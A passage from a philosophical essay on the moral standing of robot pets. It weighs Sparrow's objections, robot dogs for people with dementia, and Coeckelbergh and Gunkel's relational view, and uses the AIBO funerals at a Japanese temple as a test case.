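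Some people want a robot dog because they know it isn't a dog. An UnHerd opinion column from May 2026 that fiercely opposes robot dogs quotes comments on a YouTube page for Jennie, a robot dog that the company Tombot is developing for people with dementia. One commenter had lost a dog, couldn't face losing another and thought a robot would be perfect. Another liked the idea of a pet that didn't need feeding and wouldn't die in a dozen years. Both knew they would be getting a robot, though a few comments don't show how such people would feel after a year with one.

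Sparrow could still say that the commenters' affection would have the wrong object. He thinks love for something that can't return it adds nothing to a life, whatever the owner believes. He also thinks that much of what is good about having a dog comes from its needs, since we can be kind to it only because it gets hungry. The commenters would miss out on this. But it isn't wrong to miss out on something good, and Sparrow doesn't object to people enjoying a robot as a toy. If the engineer's evenings with her robot are like evenings with a favourite television programme, he has no reason to criticise them.

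People with advanced dementia may be unable to keep in mind that Jennie is a machine, so it would be unfair to accuse them of neglecting a duty to see the world accurately. Sparrow would blame the relatives, because he thinks we wrong somebody if we give her a robot and intend or foresee that she will treat it as a real pet. That seems too strict if the robot calms her and she has plenty of visitors. Even the column in UnHerd grants that a doll or a robot dog can help someone with dementia by giving her something to care for. Its author is more afraid that the family will stop visiting because Grandma is happy with her robot. That would be neglect, but it would be just as neglectful to stop visiting because a real dog had made her happy.

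### Standing that comes from a shared life

These arguments all assume that we should find out what a robot is before deciding how to treat it. Coeckelbergh and the American philosopher David Gunkel reject this order. As Flattery explains, they point out that philosophers disagree about which properties give a being moral status and about what words like "consciousness" mean, and that we can't be certain which beings have those properties. On their relational view, a being's moral standing comes from its relationships with others and how they respond to one another. So a family that names its robot dog, calls it "he" and makes room for it on the sofa helps to give it moral standing, rather than being right or wrong about a standing it already had.

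This is a good description of how a robot dog comes to matter to a family, but it is less convincing as an account of what we owe the robot. Disagreement about what we owe it doesn't show that the answer depends on how we treat it, just as disagreement about which mushrooms are poisonous doesn't show that their toxicity depends on how we treat them.

Shared habits can also be wrong. The followers of Descartes shared a way of treating dogs that gave no moral weight to their yelps. If moral standing came only from relationships, it would be hard to say what they got wrong. A stray that nobody had taken in would also have less standing than a pampered AIBO, though only the stray can go hungry. A defender can answer that we should examine our relationships critically and ask whom they leave out. We should, but to explain why it was wrong to leave out dogs, we have to point to something about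 dogs, most obviously that they feel pain.

Coeckelbergh has also proposed, more modestly, that a robot can have indirect standing because people care about it. A child does all the pretending with an ordinary teddy bear, but a robotic bear that responds to her helps create the illusion, so people may become more attached to it. He thinks that if a care robot comforts a patient, the rest of us shouldn't hit it, out of respect for her feelings. This seems right, and we can accept it without accepting the relational view. We already treat a widow's wedding ring with care for the same reason. If the patient grew tired of the robot and threw it out, this reason for not hitting it would disappear.

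The memorial services for AIBO are a good test of how much standing a robot can gain from a life shared with people. Sony stopped repairing the original robots in 2014. From 2015, Kofukuji, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, near Tokyo, held services for AIBOs that no longer worked. Priests chanted in front of rows of them, and afterwards a repair company used their parts to mend other people's AIBOs.

On the relational view, the services could be evidence that these robots had acquired a moral standing something like a pet's. But a service can express gratitude, or grief for a time in a family's life, without implying that the object had any claim on the family. Japanese temples and shrines also hold services for old dolls and for broken sewing needles, which people press into soft tofu to thank them for their work, and hardly anyone concludes that using a needle wrongs it.

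Even Sparrow says that if we brought up our children alongside a robot pet, we might understandably grieve when it "died", because we would have lost something that reminded us of those years. A visitor who kicked one of the AIBOs during a funeral service would wrong the owner who had sent it there, but the repair company could take the same robot apart the next day without wronging anyone if it had the owner's permission.
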